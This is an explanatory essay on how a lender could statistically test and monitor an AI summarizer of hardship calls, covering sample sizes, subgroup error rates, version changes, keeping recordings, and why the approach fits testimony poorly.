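Scripted calls may be too easy a test. In the same audit, 43.4% of the notes on recorded British consultations between real doctors and actors playing patients contained at least one verified failure. The figure was only 18.3% for scenarios that Fox and colleagues had written and filled with traps. The two sets differed in other ways too, but a lender that tested only on scripts could easily underestimate how often its summarizer fails.

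The lender also has to sample from recordings rather than notes. If it draws its test calls from accounts marked "hardship", it will never pick a call whose note left out the borrower's request for help. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) warns about test procedures like this, which systematically miss the inputs that make a system fail. A bank's list of hardship cases may be far from complete. ASIC found that banks recorded from 32 to 187 hardship notices per billion dollars of home loans, and thought differences in how banks recognized these notices probably explained some of the gap.

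The lender needs to set the rules for counting errors before the test starts, because a supplier that writes them can largely choose its own error rate. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instructions they gave a model, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

NHS England warns that scribes may work less well with some accents and dialects, with people who speak English as a second language, and with people who have speech impairments. A good average can hide a high error rate in any of these groups. Someone who understands both languages has to listen to interpreted calls, because an interpreter's mistake would otherwise enter the list of facts as if the borrower had said it. NHS England suggests a similar check when the scribe itself has translated a consultation.

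The remaining comparison is with the notes agents would have typed. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes "no worse than a baseline" among the arguments safety cases use. To test this, the lender could have both the agent and the software write a note of each call, then ask graders to mark the notes without knowing which wrote them. If agents misstate or omit a critical fact in 20% of notes and the software does so in 10%, about 200 notes of each kind would usually be enough to show the difference.

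That is much easier than proving a rate of 1 in 1,000, but it supports a much weaker claim. A tool that makes errors in 100 of every 1,000 notes may be an improvement and still be too unreliable to serve as the only account of a call. Software errors can also spread further than human ones, because a model that fails to record fee waivers does so in every call centre that uses it, while an agent who forgets them affects only their own calls.

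### How many clean notes are enough?

Suppose graders check *n* randomly chosen notes and find no critical errors. If the true error rate is *p*, and the notes are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact formula for medical trials. The approximation, 3/*n*, is called the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use it when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect.

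| Notes checked, no critical errors found | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Wrong files a year at that rate, from a million calls |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

A lender that checks 3,000 notes and finds no errors could still be adding up to 1,000 wrong notes a year to its files. The same 3,000 notes can test the limits on both omissions and false statements, because graders can look for both at once.

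Rejecting a bad tool requires checking far fewer notes. If 10% of a summarizer's notes lack a critical fact, the chance that 50 random notes are all complete is about 1 in 200. A lender should start with 50 notes and continue only if all of them are complete. GPT-5 lost about one key fact per customer-service conversation in Zhou and colleagues' test, so many tools might fail at this stage.

A good tool can also fail by bad luck. One that makes a critical error in every 3,000 notes on average, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of producing 3,000 clean notes. The lender could instead plan from the start to check about 4,750 notes and allow one error, which supports the same bound on the error rate. But it can't let the supplier keep adjusting the software and retesting until the tool passes. A tool that makes a critical error once in 1,000 notes on average will pass the 3,000-note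 test about one time in 20, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. Each attempt needs new calls, and the lender has to see the results of every attempt.

The rule also assumes that graders notice every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked before drawing any conclusion from a count of zero. If graders find only half of the critical errors, as clinicians did with omissions in one published test, 3,000 apparently clean notes show only that the rate is below 1 in 500, and the lender would need 6,000 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000.

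The lender also cannot take all its test calls from one week at one call centre. Those calls may share a script, a telephone system and a group of agents, so one success makes the next more likely. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even slight correlations between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

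How cautious the lender should be depends on the cost of being wrong. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a paper on safety tests of AI models, offers a way to calculate this. Let *L* be how many times worse it is to approve a bad system than to delay a good one, and let *O*₀ be the odds, before any tests, that the system is bad. The clean tests must shrink those odds to a fraction no larger than

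τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*₀)

If approving a bad system is 100 times worse and the odds start even, τ is 0.01. Under the paper's assumptions, that takes 915 clean tests for a failure rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

### What happens when each group needs its own test?

The 3,000 notes establish an error rate for callers as a whole. If 2% of callers have a strong regional accent, the sample contains about 60 of their calls, and even if all 60 notes are clean, they show only that the error rate for that group is below about 5%. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for each of eight groups, the lender needs 24,000 clean notes, or 48,000 if it also wants separate results for good and bad telephone lines within each group.

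At 20 minutes each, checking 3,000 notes would take 1,000 hours and checking 24,000 would take 8,000. A large bank could spare that time. NatWest says call summaries and simpler complaint responses have saved it more than 70,000 hours. Smaller lenders that buy the same product could share the cost of a common test, then each check a few hundred of their own calls.

Even an excellent tool would probably make a mistake somewhere in the eight groups. A tool that averages one error per 10,000 notes has less than a one-in-ten chance of producing 24,000 notes without an error. A realistic plan would therefore use larger samples and allow a few errors.

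Some groups of calls are too small for testing to establish a low error rate. A lender with 600 interpreted hardship calls a year could check the summary of every call, find no errors, and still be unable to rule out an error rate just under 1 in 200. It should either have a person check all of those summaries against the recordings or not use the summarizer for those calls.

Targeted tests can find faults faster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) studied small language models on variations of school maths problems and found that a small set of inputs caused a disproportionate share of failures. A lender testing call notes could look for calls in which someone corrects an amount, refuses an offer without saying no, or talks over the agent. The lender can't treat the error rate in these calls as the overall rate, because it chose them for being difficult.

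### Checks after approval

A lender that audits 250 random recordings a month checks 3,000 a year. If a software update introduces errors into 1 note in 100, a month's audit has a 92% chance of including at least one bad note. At 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 22%. The lender could also track how often certain facts appear across all its notes. If 12% of notes normally mention a promise by the agent and the figure suddenly drops to 2%, something has probably gone wrong.

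Lenders' existing quality checks are mostly too small to provide this proof. ASIC found in late 2023 that lenders typically assessed between two and six hardship cases or calls per staff member each month, and in some cases it couldn't tell whether this gave meaningful assurance. One lender passed an account without comment even though its hardship team had failed to act on a request from a customer escaping family violence. Problems often arose when one team handed a case to another, so an audit should check what happened after the call as well as the content of the note. Lenders' hardship support has improved since then, though more slowly at some lenders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ASIC urges ongoing customer focus following welcome improvements in hardship support* (2025).

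Someone other than the supplier has to count the summarizer's errors. NHS England tells health organisations to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. Its register of suppliers is a weaker safeguard, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their evidence is complete. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives outside assessors a particularly important role in verifying AI systems, partly because the public cares as much about who checks them as about how.

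Each statement in the note should link to the moment in the recording that supports it, and the note should be labeled as written by software. NHS England recommends putting such a label at the end of a letter or summary. In a loan file, the label would need to stay with the text when staff copy it elsewhere, and it would be more useful if it also showed which sentences the agent had changed.

Borrowers should see the note as well. Under British data protection law, people can ask an organisation to correct inaccurate or incomplete information about them, but borrowers can't use that right if they don't know what the note says. After the call, the lender could send a short message: "You told us you lost your job. You will pay £215 on 15 March. We will waive March's late fee. Is anything wrong or missing?" The lender would have to ask first whether a message is safe, because a borrower with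 a violent partner may not want one on her phone.

Approval should end when the model changes. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that self-driving cars need some new road testing for each software version, although earlier evidence can reduce the amount. Buyers of summarizers may not know the version has changed. Fox and colleagues audited three products, and none gave them a version number. A lender's contract could require notice of changes, and the lender could then run the old and new versions on the same recordings. Staff would first examine the notes that differ on a critical fact, then check a fresh random sample for errors that both versions make.

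Version numbers also help the lender repair the damage from a fault. Suppose an update makes the summarizer omit agents' promises for nine days before anyone notices. At a million calls a year, the faulty version would write about 25,000 notes. If the lender has logged which version wrote each note and where staff copied it, it can summarize those calls again with a working version, compare the results and contact the borrowers whose notes lost a promise. It can't identify those borrowers if it has deleted the recordings.

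### Is it worth keeping every recording?

NHS England says that a health organisation could delete the recording and transcript once a professional has approved the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. It suggests telling patients that the recording will be deleted. Lenders also have good reasons to delete recordings. A hardship call may contain details of an illness, a divorce or somebody else's debts. A stolen recording reveals far more than a stolen note, and some borrowers will say less if they know the lender will keep the recording for years.

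The cost of storage is a weaker objection to keeping recordings. Ten minutes of ordinary telephone audio takes up about 5 megabytes, so a million calls of that length need about 5 terabytes, which is cheap. Security, staff time and handling requests for copies cost more.

For loan calls, the case for keeping recordings is stronger than the privacy objection, provided that the lender limits who can listen. Without recordings, the lender can't settle a dispute about what the borrower said, audit its notes or trace the effects of a fault. It could encrypt them, keep them away from sales and collections staff, open them only for those purposes, and delete each one when the time for complaints and legal claims has passed. Under British law, someone who challenges the accuracy of their data can ask the organisation to restrict its use, which also prevents deletion until the organisation has dealt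 with the challenge. But this doesn't help a borrower who discovers the error after the lender has deleted the recording.

If the lender compromises by keeping only the recordings of hardship calls, and uses the notes to identify them, it will delete the recordings of calls whose notes left out the hardship, which are the ones it most needs to keep.

### Extracts, or no summary at all

This assurance case would not work for summaries of testimony. Lending rules and the agreement reached on a hardship call determine most of the call's critical facts, so practitioners can list them in advance. In an asylum interview, a visit by soldiers in January may seem trivial until someone compares it with another record. In a trial, the two sides may disagree about which facts matter, and a list that both accepted would probably leave out the ones in dispute.

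Testing is harder too, because checking 3,000 long interviews at three hours each would take 9,000 hours. In its pilot, the Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes between asylum cases with and without AI summaries for the most common nationality. But it had too few cases to test every group fully, and it hadn't chosen the two participating units to be representative.

A court or asylum authority could make a narrower claim, for example that the software finds at least 99% of the passages about a subject the reader has named. Testers can check this by marking every passage about repayments in a set of transcripts and counting how many the software returns. The software would return extracts in the speakers' own words, with page and line numbers. Like Duan and colleagues' system for loan trials, it could still miss a passage, and a reader who named the wrong subject would miss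 more. The decision maker would still have to read the transcript, using the extracts as an index.

Some loan calls shouldn't have an automatic summary. NHS England leaves professionals to decide whether a conversation is too sensitive for an AI scribe. Call-centre leaders at a forum run by the trade body CCMA (2026) said that AI struggles to detect changes in tone, hesitations and unusual requests, which can alert a skilled agent to a customer in difficulty. One described a call in which a single word led an agent to contact the emergency services. For a call like that, an agent's own note and a link to the recording would be safer than an automatic summary.

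Refusing to use summaries also has drawbacks, particularly where agents' own notes are poor. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, points out that without enough assurance people may adopt a system too late as well as too soon. Lenders can, however, approve a summarizer for only part of the record. If it passes the tests for amounts and dates but keeps leaving out promises, the lender could let it fill in the payment details and have the agent type the promises.
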